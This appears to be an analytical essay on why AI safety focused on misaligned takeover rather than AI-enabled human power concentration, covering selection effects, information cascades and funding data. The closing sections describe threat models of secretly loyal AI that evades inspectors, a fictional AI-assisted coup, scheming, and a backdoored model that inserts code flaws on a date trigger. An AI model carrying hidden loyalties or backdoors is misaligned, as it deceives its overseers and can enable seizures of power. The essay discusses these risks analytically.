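Ana is better than Ben at both alignment and power concentration work. But in the time she takes to complete one project on power concentration, she could complete two on alignment. In the time Ben takes, he could complete only half of one. If both divide their year equally between the problems, they complete 3.5 alignment projects and 2.5 on power concentration. If Ben works only on power concentration and Ana spends a sixth of her year on it and the rest on alignment, they still complete 2.5 power concentration projects, but 5 on alignment instead of 3.5.

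Ana should work only on alignment unless a power-concentration project is worth more than two alignment projects, and Ben should work only on power concentration unless a project there is worth less than half an alignment project. Between those two values, each should specialise, even if they agree that a power-concentration project is worth one and a half times as much as an alignment project. A community of 85 people like Ana and 15 like Ben would then have 85% of its people working on alignment.

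The example doesn't specify how likely either catastrophe is. The 85% describes who joined the field, not how much of the risk comes from takeover. The likelihood of each catastrophe affects how much a project is worth, so if power concentration became far more likely, Ana should eventually switch. But her staying on alignment shows only that she doesn't think the power concentration project is worth more than twice as much.

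Specialisation could go too far for two reasons. In the example, the tenth alignment project is worth as much as the first, but more work usually adds less value as an area gets crowded. Ana's abilities are also treated as fixed, although she might be able to learn enough constitutional law in a year to change the numbers.

Skills can also affect people's beliefs about how likely a danger is, which is harder to defend because having a skill is not evidence about the world. Someone trained in machine learning can turn a worry about deceptive AI into a precise question and perhaps test it within days, but she may have no idea how to study whether soldiers would obey an illegal order. The danger that she can describe in detail, and that comes up every day at work, may start to seem more likely. It could also start to seem less likely, since an engineer who makes steady progress on a problem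 may decide that it is solvable.

### How selection by belief raises a field's estimates

People also join because of what they already believe. Among people who study the argument that misaligned AI will take over, for example, those who find it more convincing may be more likely to make a career of working on the problem.

| Their estimate of takeover | People who study the argument | Share who join the field | Number who join |
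|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| 10% | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 60% | 30 |

The average estimate is 4.8% among all 1,000 people and about 27% among the 68 who join. A survey of the field would therefore give an average estimate more than five times as high as a survey of everyone who had considered the argument, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

The right answer may not be 4.8%, since the 50 people at the top may have understood the argument best and many of the 800 may have spent only an afternoon on it. But in this model, the field's average would be well above the wider group's whether the argument was good or bad, so the gap is weak evidence for the argument.

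The model also concerns the level of risk, and applying it to the division of risk among causes requires a further assumption. Suppose the same 1,000 people also estimate the risk of AI-enabled coups, that their average is again 4.8%, and that their views on coups are unrelated to their views on takeover. Takeover then makes up half of the two risks combined among all 1,000 people, but about 85% among the 68 who join, because they joined over takeover and have only average views on coups.

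The distortion disappears if the field recruits people worried about coups just as readily, or if the same people worry about both equally, perhaps because both fears follow from expecting AI to become extremely powerful. Selection can therefore explain an emphasis on takeover only if it favours people who worry about takeover in particular. It probably did favour them, because the field introduced itself through Yudkowsky's essays and *Superintelligence*.

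Some direct evidence of selection by belief comes from 2026. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* says MATS wanted to know whether applicants were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". It asked them to rank AI risks and scored each person from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* treats this score as separate from the formula for skills. In its overall review, MATS called the score a "cheap, effective screen" and recommended keeping it, but not trusting it blindly.

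A programme that screens applicants this way will tend to admit people who already share its priorities. The screen favours the kind of person the model describes if takeover is at the top of the reference ordering, but works against the old emphasis on takeover if misuse or power concentration is at the top. The score might still help to identify good applicants, because people who have read more about AI risk may both do better research and give more conventional rankings.

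### Trammell's and Sempere's arguments

The economist Philip Trammell proposed a more elaborate version of the selection argument, which LessWrong readers discussed in 2020. Noosphere89 (2025) brought it back to the forum in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. Trammell wanted to explain why most people who have studied an unusual claim in depth believe it. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who are unimpressed stop there. The rest raise objections, hear replies, and again either stop or continue. After several rounds, nearly everyone left is a believer, because only people who found the early arguments convincing heard the later ones.

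The effect is strongest when the argument is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose there are five steps, and at each one a random 80% of the people still listening agree. Of 1,000 people, about 328 accept all five. The other 672 drop out at different points, each after rejecting a step that four out of five people accept. To the believers, each sceptic seems to have made an elementary mistake. Almost everyone who knows the whole argument agrees with the believers, but two thirds of the original group would reject the conclusion if they heard the argument to the end.

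In the 2025 discussion, Noosphere89 quoted an exchange with another writer, 1a3orn, who pointed out that the worse an early step is, the fewer critics will get past it, so the later steps will attract fewer objections.

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the professional forecaster Nuño Sempere observed that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing arguments for AI risk, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against it. A neuroscientist or an engineer who finds the idea absurd will usually go back to their own work. Their offhand objections may be easy to answer, but they might have produced much stronger ones if they had worked on them for years.

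Sempere's colleagues in the forecasting group Samotsvety compared the situation to Christian apologetics, where a believer can find a prepared answer to every common objection and may sincerely feel that the other side has lost the debate. One colleague added that the same is true of people who defend evolution against creationists, and the defenders of evolution are right. Feeling that you have won an argument is therefore poor evidence of whether you are right.

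Sempere also suspected that some of the persuasion was social. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field works, often became more worried about AI. His experience of a rationality camp led him to think that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods makes them more receptive to new ideas, true or false. An instructor there told him the camp had since become independent of the organisation that used to run it and had tried to reduce this effect.

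He drew the fairly mild conclusion that estimates of 70% or 80% for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes were probably wrong, and put the chance of doom by 2070 at about 10%. He also admitted that he was arguing partly against views he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. He didn't discuss how the risk divides among causes, and his argument applies to that question only if people have put more effort into arguments about misaligned AI than about other AI catastrophes, which was certainly true for most of the field's history.

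### Replies to the selection arguments

The most general reply is that every field attracts people who think its subject matters. One EA Forum participant, himself sceptical of extreme pessimism about AI, offered to bet that the same pattern exists in work on pandemics, climate change and animal welfare, and probably in national defence. Few people would dismiss climate scientists on these grounds, but selection matters more in fields where outsiders have less evidence to check. Climate scientists have a century of temperature measurements that persuade people with no interest in joining the field, while AI safety researchers have no comparable record of past takeovers.

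The same participant thought most people who had considered the matter carefully would agree that misaligned AI was the most likely cause of human extinction this century. He objected to the field's high probability estimates and to the claim that nothing else was as important. So someone can take selection seriously and reject those estimates but still accept the field's ranking of extinction risks. Permanent dictatorship would not appear in that ranking because it would not necessarily kill everyone.

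Another reply is that belief can come from studying the question. Raemon, a LessWrong writer who answered Noosphere89, at first held back because the arguments were complicated and a clever person might be able to argue for anything. Over four years, reading the critics, including Hanson, helped change Raemon's mind, because they didn't seem to address the main points. This is a better reason than counting believers, but Trammell's model predicts the same experience, since each critic stops at a step the believer finds obvious. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but maintained that the filter is so hard to remove that arguments alone can provide only limited evidence.

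A participant in the 2020 discussion thought Trammell had overlooked what happens to people who stay. If a claim is false and there are enough arguments about it, even people who happened to hear the best arguments for it first will eventually hear the weak ones and the good objections. They may end up with more accurate beliefs than the people who left early. But they would have to keep listening to objections after joining, and Sempere argues that few people are producing good ones.

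A member of the communications staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disputed that too, arguing that machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on catastrophic risk and have a strong incentive to say their work is safe. The institute was founded to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that advanced AI was dangerous, against the mood of the technology enthusiasts around him. That history counts against the idea that the institute's founders were simply afraid from the start. It is less relevant to the people who joined later, when the institute was already known for its warnings.

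Sceptics can also stay out of the field for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to spend a career arguing that it isn't 30%, and could earn more by building AI. Their absence therefore doesn't show whether their arguments were good or had been refuted.

Some optimists joined the field despite the filter. The Alignment Newsletter summarised conversations with four researchers who expected people to solve AI safety "by default", including Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter. They found the traditional arguments for AI risk relatively unconvincing and thought a sudden jump in AI's abilities relatively unlikely. One of Sempere's colleagues was less reassured, noting that even Shah and Garfinkel thought AI was a very big deal. If these two were the field's sceptics, its range of opinion was narrow.

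### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what people believe when they arrive, how their views change, and whether those views depend on the job.

| Explanation | Takeover's share of the risk, according to newcomers | Change after several years | Technical and governance staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People join because they already fear takeover | High | Little | Similar, if the same arguments recruited both |
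| Skills decide only what people work on | Close to that of informed outsiders | Little | Similar estimates despite different jobs |
| Skills make some dangers seem more likely | May already differ by training | The gap may widen with experience | Technical staff give takeover a larger share |
| Studying the question produces the belief | Close to that of informed outsiders | Rises | Depends on how much each person has studied |

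A rise in average worry about takeover over time would still be hard to interpret, because people might be responding to good evidence or to their colleagues. The average could also rise without anyone becoming more worried, if people who lose interest in takeover leave the field. A proper study would have to keep surveying people after they leave.

The evidence so far consists mostly of individual histories, which show that people's views can change in either direction after they join the field. One alignment researcher described himself as an optimist who had become steadily more pessimistic since starting to work on the problem full time. Garfinkel became less pessimistic, as did most respondents to the survey by Clarke and colleagues, at least about the "Superintelligence" scenario.

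Clarke and colleagues wrote to both safety and governance researchers, and comparing the two groups would be an easy first step. MATS could make a better comparison because it already has applicants' rankings of the risks. In summer 2026 it made 126 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list, and it could ask both groups to rank the risks again in three years. If both had started close to the reference ordering and stayed there, selection would be the better explanation. If only the fellows had moved towards it, the fellowship or the jobs that followed would be the likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since many people on the waiting list will find other work in the field. Applicants also have a reason to give the ranking they think MATS wants, but an anonymous survey with no effect on admissions would deal with that.

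## How funding and deference can preserve an early focus

A field's emphasis can become path dependent if each year's grants and hires depend on the previous year's. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how this happens when people choose between competing technologies. Customers differ in which technology they prefer at first, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an effect Arthur called increasing returns. If enough people who prefer one technology happen to choose early, it gets so far ahead that even those who would have preferred its rival choose it, which he called lock-in. The winner can't be predicted from customers' preferences alone, and the losing technology might have served them better in the long run.

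A simple model of this feedback is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is two in three. After three reds in a row, the chance is four in five.

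The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The early draws affect the final share most. When the urn holds two red balls and one blue, the next draw moves red's share from 67% to 75% or 50%. When it holds 80 red balls and 20 blue, the next draw moves red's share from 80% to 80.2% or 79.2%. From that point, the final share has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within about four percentage points of 80%.

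In AI safety, a red ball could be anything that makes further work on misaligned takeover more likely. An organisation that wins a grant can show the results when it applies for the next one. A researcher who learns to supervise alignment projects can train several newcomers, some of whom will become supervisors. A published research agenda gives a student somewhere to start. Shared vocabulary also helps, because people can describe one takeover concern briefly as a "treacherous turn", whereas someone worried about a coup must first explain how AI is involved.

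One insider thinks the field's early focus still affects which questions people ask. In the comments on the LessWrong post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, its author wrote that the field had tended to dismiss the possibility that a world run by a few humans could be at least as bad as one run by AI. He or she attributed this partly to "founder effects", because Yudkowsky either didn't believe such claims or didn't want to emphasise them. This is one person's impression, but it fits what Yudkowsky wrote at the time about human ambition being a separate issue.

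### Where the urn is a poor model

Funding differs from drawing balls blindly from an urn that never loses any, because funders can read proposals and change their minds, and organisations can close. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history that sorts 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, notes that the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from technical research to communications and policy the same year. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of its recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

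The 67% comes from a period with only nine events, and the history covers recent years much more thoroughly. Still, the field's oldest technical programme, the mathematical study of idealised agents, has nearly disappeared, which would be very unlikely if early draws had fixed the choice of method. This doesn't show that the choice of danger has changed too, because a researcher who gives up proofs for experiments on language models may still be trying to prevent the same takeover.

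The urn model also leaves out an opposing feedback. Funders who care about neglectedness favour problems that get fewer resources, which is like adding a ball of the *opposite* colour after each draw. Under that rule, the shares would approach half and half whatever the first draws were. Considering neglectedness should therefore protect the effective altruists who fund much of AI safety from lock-in, provided they apply it to the problems within AI safety as well as to AI safety as a whole.

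### Where the money and people go

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects directly, profiles 13 grantmakers in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The seven largest by expected giving in 2026 are listed below. Many of the figures are estimates from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it supports within AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Reducing catastrophic risks from AI |
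| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly grants it recommends to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe, international cooperation |
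| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk from AI, including ways to restrict AI |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Projects that its evaluators recommend |

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provides about 70% of the listed total in 2025 and a little over half in 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The funders are also not fully independent of one another. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round and has contributed to Lightcone Commons. Lightcone's 15 evaluators, who help direct new money, include Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky, a founder of the field who described the problem two decades ago.

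*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It groups grants by kind of work, so these totals don't show how much goes to each danger. Combining figures from different sources and years gives only an approximate division by danger.

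| Area | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | About 600 in 2025 | $24.6 million in itemised grants in 2023 |
| Governance and other non-technical work | About 500 in 2025 | $18.4 million in itemised governance grants in 2023 |
| Misuse | No separate count | Over $150 million from Coefficient for biosecurity in the first eight months or so of 2026 |
| AI-enabled power concentration | A few dozen in 2025 | One public grant round, of $4 million, by September 2025, plus private funding |

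The first two headcounts come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), and the grants beside them come from *A genealogy of AI safety*. The rows overlap. Governance researchers may work on any of the dangers, and biosecurity grants also protect against pandemics unrelated to AI. Governance funding grew very quickly from $0.4 million in 2018, so the old technical focus did not keep new money out of policy. Power concentration stands out for having hardly any dedicated money. Only one of Manifund's 13 profiles lists it as a subject, and that profile belongs to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which started in September 2026.

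Field-building received $326 million, making it the largest category of itemised grants in the history. It includes fellowships and other infrastructure, as well as a large British government programme. These grants can do the most to preserve an early focus because they produce future applicants and supervisors. However, grants do not fully determine which research gets done. Interpretability attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants, probably because AI companies pay many of the people who do it.

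### How large the gap is

80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer doing so full time. For comparison, its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives about 300 people working on AI risk in 2022 and cites the 2025 count of 1,100. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the number at about 400. The 1,100 may be too low because it includes only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks a few thousand people now work on major AI risks.

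If "a few dozen" means 36, the ratio is about 31 to one with the count of 1,100 and 83 to one with the figure of 3,000. But both larger numbers include people who work on other dangers. The 2022 estimate accompanied an article about existential risks from AI in general. In *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, Qureshi (2025) explains that the old article highlighted misaligned power-seeking without focusing on it entirely, whereas its replacement is only about that danger. Comparing the two current profiles therefore means comparing a whole field with the specialists in one part of it. If half of the 1,100 worked mainly on takeover, the ratio would be about 15 to one.

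In May 2026 Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied to Michelle Hutchinson's essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). He guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into AI-enabled concentration of human power. He gave no calculation and ended the guess with a question mark. He also thought the ratio was "out of whack", and that growing interest in power concentration was partly a correction.

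The headcounts fall within MacAskill's range, so the gap is probably at least tenfold. That is much larger than the gap between the probabilities people in the field have given. Under logarithmic returns, a 30-to-one split would be right if the product of probability, stakes and tractability were 30 times as large for takeover as for power concentration. The probabilities in Christiano's 2023 estimates differ by much less than that. Someone defending the split would have to argue that work on power concentration achieves much less per person, or that judges, journalists and legislators already do most of what is needed.

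80,000 Hours gives some support to the first defence. Despite ranking the problem so highly, it advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly, because nobody yet knows what works and badly executed plans could backfire. It also points out that an alignment audit serves both causes, since it can reveal that an AI system has been following its own goals or that someone inside the company has tampered with it. Counting auditors only as alignment researchers therefore overstates the gap.

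### How a field can agree on little evidence

Deference could preserve an early focus even if money were spread evenly. In an *information cascade*, people sensibly copy those who spoke before them, until new opinions add nothing to what the group knows.

Suppose people take turns to say publicly whether takeover deserves most of the field's effort. Each has studied the question alone, with a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. The first two say yes. The third has concluded no, but she has heard two opposing opinions as reliable as her own, so she says yes. The fourth realises that she would have said yes whatever she had concluded, so he learns nothing from her answer. That leaves him in the same position she was in, and he says yes too, as does everyone after him.

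If people trust their own judgement when their evidence is evenly balanced, such a group will settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, no matter how many members it has. A secret ballot of 101 people would get it wrong less than once in ten thousand votes. Each person is still right to go along, because someone who joins after the cascade has begun will be right about 84% of the time by agreeing, compared with 70% by relying on her own study. But the group is worse off, because a hundred people now agree on the basis of two people's evidence.

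People can average their own risk estimates with other people's, but they can count the same opinion many times when they do. Suppose a newcomer would put the probability of takeover at 5% on her own and hears ten colleagues say 30%. If she gives all 11 opinions equal weight, she arrives at about 28%. But if the ten colleagues all got their figure from one respected researcher, she has heard only one other opinion, and averaging it with her own should give her 17.5%.

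The evidence that people in the field do this is only suggestive. Hutchinson came to rank dangers that would not cause extinction somewhat higher than before, and worried that this was partly because she was deferring to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasoning behind it. She was discussing priorities rather than a probability, and the deference she described moved her away from the traditional focus, which suggests that deference can spread a new emphasis as well as preserve an old one.

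For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them to answer from their own understanding as far as possible, rather than defer to others. Many still said that misaligned takeover was the main threat, but there was more opposition to the standard views than expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might suppose. Public agreement may have partly hidden private doubt, or outsiders may simply have had an outdated picture of the field. McLean didn't also ask the experts what they believed after taking others' views into account, so the interviews can't show how much deference had narrowed the range of views.

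Social pressure can keep someone working on alignment after they have lowered their estimate of the risk. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify spending a career on preventing it. But the same argument would apply to a small chance of permanent dictatorship, so it gives him no reason to stay with alignment in particular.

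### Ahmed and colleagues' study of the field

The fullest academic account of these habits is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her co-authors. They examined how social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain the field in four areas: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

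They found that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. She learns about the problem, the people who work on it and the standards for judging that work at the same time.

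In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune was flowing into the field. She wanted to know how a close-knit community would use the money. Some of it paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and they saw it as an ordinary research grant without asking about the ideas behind it. She had wondered whether the community would still exist a year later. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in November 2022, but by 2024 the community was bigger than ever. Its survival suggests the field did not depend on one donor, though ChatGPT's release that same month brought it much new attention.

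The study is better evidence that the field has ways of reproducing its ideas than that those ideas are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and mostly left aside parallel ones, such as AI ethics. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether AI safety is unusually inward-looking or resembles any young field with its own conferences and job boards. The study also doesn't separate takeover from other catastrophes, and forums and prizes could sustain a focus on coups equally well.

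The way the paper was published is also a reason for some caution. It appeared in a special issue on ideology and power in AI, whose editors had gathered critical papers that were struggling to get published, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors said earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from naming power or criticising the community. If so, ordinary peer review was also biased. But reviewers who share a critical outlook may miss objections the people under study would raise, which is much the same complaint that critics make about AI safety.

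Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, AI safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths. But the separation is incomplete. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper that maps collaboration on AI safety publications, finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies.

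### Why a well-run field might look the same

Cancer researchers also train their successors, share a vocabulary and win grants on the strength of earlier grants, but people don't usually conclude from this that cancer gets too much attention. A field may concentrate on a problem because the problem is large and each result makes the next one easier to get.

Suppose the first alignment project produces one unit of value, and each later project produces 0.1 units more than the one before because it can use earlier tools and results. Twenty alignment projects then produce 39 units. If work on power concentration followed the same pattern, ten projects on each problem would produce only 29 units in total. The field produces more by concentrating on one problem, even though both are equally important.

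By the same arithmetic, a field could become locked in to its early focus, in Arthur's sense, without bias, copying or mistaken probabilities. Suppose a power-concentration project is worth 30% more than an alignment project at the same stage, but the field has already completed ten alignment projects. The next alignment project is worth 2 units and the first power-concentration project is worth 1.3, so a funder who considers one grant at a time will always choose alignment. Switching is better only for a funder who plans to support at least 48 more projects.

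It is uncertain whether alignment research builds on itself this way. Experimental methods and trained supervisors carry over from one project to the next, but AI systems change quickly, which can make last year's results obsolete. As the easy problems run out, the diminishing returns that the neglectedness formula is based on should eventually outweigh the gains from building on earlier work.

### What lock-in and good reasons predict

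Rapid growth makes the two explanations easier to tell apart. Suppose a field that spends $95 million on takeover and $5 million on power concentration grows sixfold. Under the urn model, spending would rise to about $570 million and $30 million. Funders who thought the right division was three to one would aim for $450 million and $150 million. Coefficient's AI safety giving has grown about sixfold since 2024, so sorting its new grants by danger would help show which explanation fits better. A lack of good proposals could hold back spending on power concentration for a while, but funders who wanted to correct the balance would pay people to develop proposals.

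A more direct test would be for evaluators from outside the field to compare the weakest alignment projects that funders accepted with the strongest power-concentration projects they rejected. If the rejected projects were consistently better, habit would be the likelier explanation for the funders' choices. The evaluators would need to consider long-term value, because judging each project separately would repeat the mistake of the funder who never switches.

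If alignment research builds on itself, progress per dollar should rise each year, or at least not fall much. If a field keeps its share of funding while its results per dollar fall behind those of other fields, it is probably being funded because of its past rather than its current results.

A survey could test for a cascade by asking people for two estimates of each danger, one from their own reasoning and one that takes others' views into account. If people mainly hold their views for reasons they have worked out themselves, the two sets should have similar averages. Heavy copying would make the second set much more uniform and could pull its average towards the figures of a few well-known researchers. The way opinion changes could also help identify a cascade. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it can reverse quickly once a few respected people change their minds, and many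 of those who follow will struggle to explain what convinced them. If people change their minds for good reasons, they should be able to name the evidence, and those who know it best should change first. Interest in power concentration has grown since 2023, so the early focus is not completely locked in, but that growth could be a response to evidence or the start of another cascade.

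## The turn toward human power concentration since 2023

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked leaders in AI safety where the community should put more effort. They agreed most strongly on the danger of people using AI to take over, although only a few dozen people had worked on it the year before. This quick change helps test the explanations for the older emphasis on misaligned takeover, because each predicts something different.

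| Explanation | When interest should grow | Who should lead | What budgets should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Slowly, as newcomers replace older members | Outsiders and newcomers | Keep nearly the same proportions |
| Response to evidence | Soon after events that affect the probabilities | Whoever knows the new evidence best | Follow opinion, after a delay |
| Fashion | Soon after a few respected people take up the subject | Well-connected insiders | Follow the enthusiasm, then drift back if it passes |

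These predictions overlap. Respected people may take up a subject because of new evidence, and even well-founded views can take a year or two to affect budgets, since projects must first be designed and staffed. Fashion would be the best explanation if people had ignored an argument for years and then accepted it when nothing relevant had changed. People had been making such arguments for years.

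### Caplan and Critch

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky and one on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan asked whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to fall or whether the world had been lucky. He noticed that Soviet and Chinese communism were most secure when they performed worst. Stalin and Mao starved millions and ruled until they died. Their regimes softened because successors such as Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth.

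Caplan thought the existence of freer countries did much to change those leaders' minds. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by isolating itself, but it would then stop learning from others and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could easily remove it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no neighbours.

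Technology could also help such a regime last. Caplan expected better surveillance to help little, because he saw the real threat as secret doubters inside the party. He thought brain scans or genetic tests might keep those doubters out, and life extension might remove the need for a dictator to have a successor.

He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and 25% if it fell to one. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of world government.

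AI played almost no part in Caplan's argument. Bostrom had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI could subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do this. He therefore rejected the step from a technical lead to world domination that made Yudkowsky and Bostrom so worried about AI. He also warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe might become the excuse for a world government. He repeated his 5% estimate in a blog post for Econlib (2008), where he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

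Caplan's argument becomes more worrying if AI can do the work of officials and soldiers. An obedient AI system would not lose faith in the regime after a trip abroad, so a ruler who relied on such systems would have fewer secret doubters to fear. Caplan didn't make this connection himself. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cited his chapter before the organisation wrote about AI-enabled power grabs, so at least part of the community knew his work.

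In November 2020, Andrew Critch, who worked at an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He argued that progress on alignment would not be enough to keep humanity safe. He pointed out that most alignment research considers one AI system serving one person or institution. The world will contain many of each, and he worried about how they would interact.

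Critch scored ten research areas for how much they would help prevent an existential catastrophe. He gave preference learning, which teaches an AI what a person wants, 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, got 7, and research on holding AI systems and their makers accountable got 8. Interpretability also got 8, so he wasn't simply ranking governance above technical work. He reasoned that companies can more easily call a public demand impossible when the method for meeting it doesn't exist, so developing the method in advance would make the demand harder to refuse.

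Critch's follow-up, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), contains stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system causing it. Dictators were not his main worry, but one reader of his earlier post described that danger more directly, saying that if researchers learned to align AI with individual users but not with society, a small minority might gain absolute power and abuse it. Another participant asked how technical research would prevent this, since a group that already had power would have little reason to use methods for representing everyone else.

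Critch later complained that when he said alignment was not the most valuable thing to work on at the margin, researchers such as Christiano took him to mean that nobody should work on it. He thought almost everyone worried about existential risk from AI was working on alignment and almost nobody was working on cooperation among many people and systems. The lock-in explanation fits this reception well, but the community's failure to follow him is only weak evidence that it couldn't change its mind. Critch was mostly describing a different danger from a coup, and in 2020 neither he nor his critics had seen AI systems capable enough to test their predictions.

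### From OpenAI's board to AI-enabled coups

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

The crisis gave people who feared power concentration some evidence. The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman but could not keep him out, so a safeguard that had looked strong failed. However, Altman won because his employees supported him. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems would not need that support, and his employees could no longer restrain him by threatening to leave.

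Three months later, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, talked to more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers, at two events. Todd (2024) summarised their views in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a forum post that May. According to his summary, the community was plausibly "somewhat too focused on risks from misalignment" compared with misuse and power concentration. Very little work was going into problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, though most of these areas could not yet absorb many people. Todd couldn't name the people he had spoken to, so readers can't tell how widely the field shared this view.

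The detailed case came in April 2025 with *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They started from the point that a ruler who can replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI no longer needs their cooperation, and they identified three risk factors:

- *Singular loyalty.* A head of state or company leader could replace people with AI systems that openly obey only him. This would be most dangerous in an army.
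- *Secret loyalty.* Someone could build AI systems that seem to respect the law but covertly serve one person. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to the systems they help design.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people could keep for themselves AI that is better than any human expert at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

These factors can reinforce one another. In the report's fictional example, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Those systems make every later system secretly loyal to him, including the ones that run military drones and tanks. Outside inspectors don't detect the secret loyalty because his project's technology is far ahead of theirs. When the president tries to escalate a conflict, the head of the project has robots surround the White House.

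Davidson defended the idea in an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though few in mature democracies. Davidson thought military AI might make democracies vulnerable too. A company leader who secretly used 1% of the computing power needed to develop the most advanced AI could have the equivalent of a million capable people planning how to seize power.

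He also argued that secret loyalties were technically more plausible than *scheming*, in which an AI develops a hidden agenda that nobody intended. Scheming has to arise by accident, whereas someone who wants a secretly loyal AI can work hard to create one and hide it from testers. Researchers had already trained a model to write secure code when it saw that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when it saw 2024. Davidson thought testers could still catch a secret loyalty in the systems of the time, because those systems could not pursue a hidden agenda very skillfully.

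This is a good argument about what people could build, but it doesn't show that a coup is more likely than a misaligned takeover. Unlike scheming, secret loyalty in an AI requires someone who wants to seize power, has enough access to change the training process and can avoid exposure.

### Would preventing coups make AI takeover more likely?

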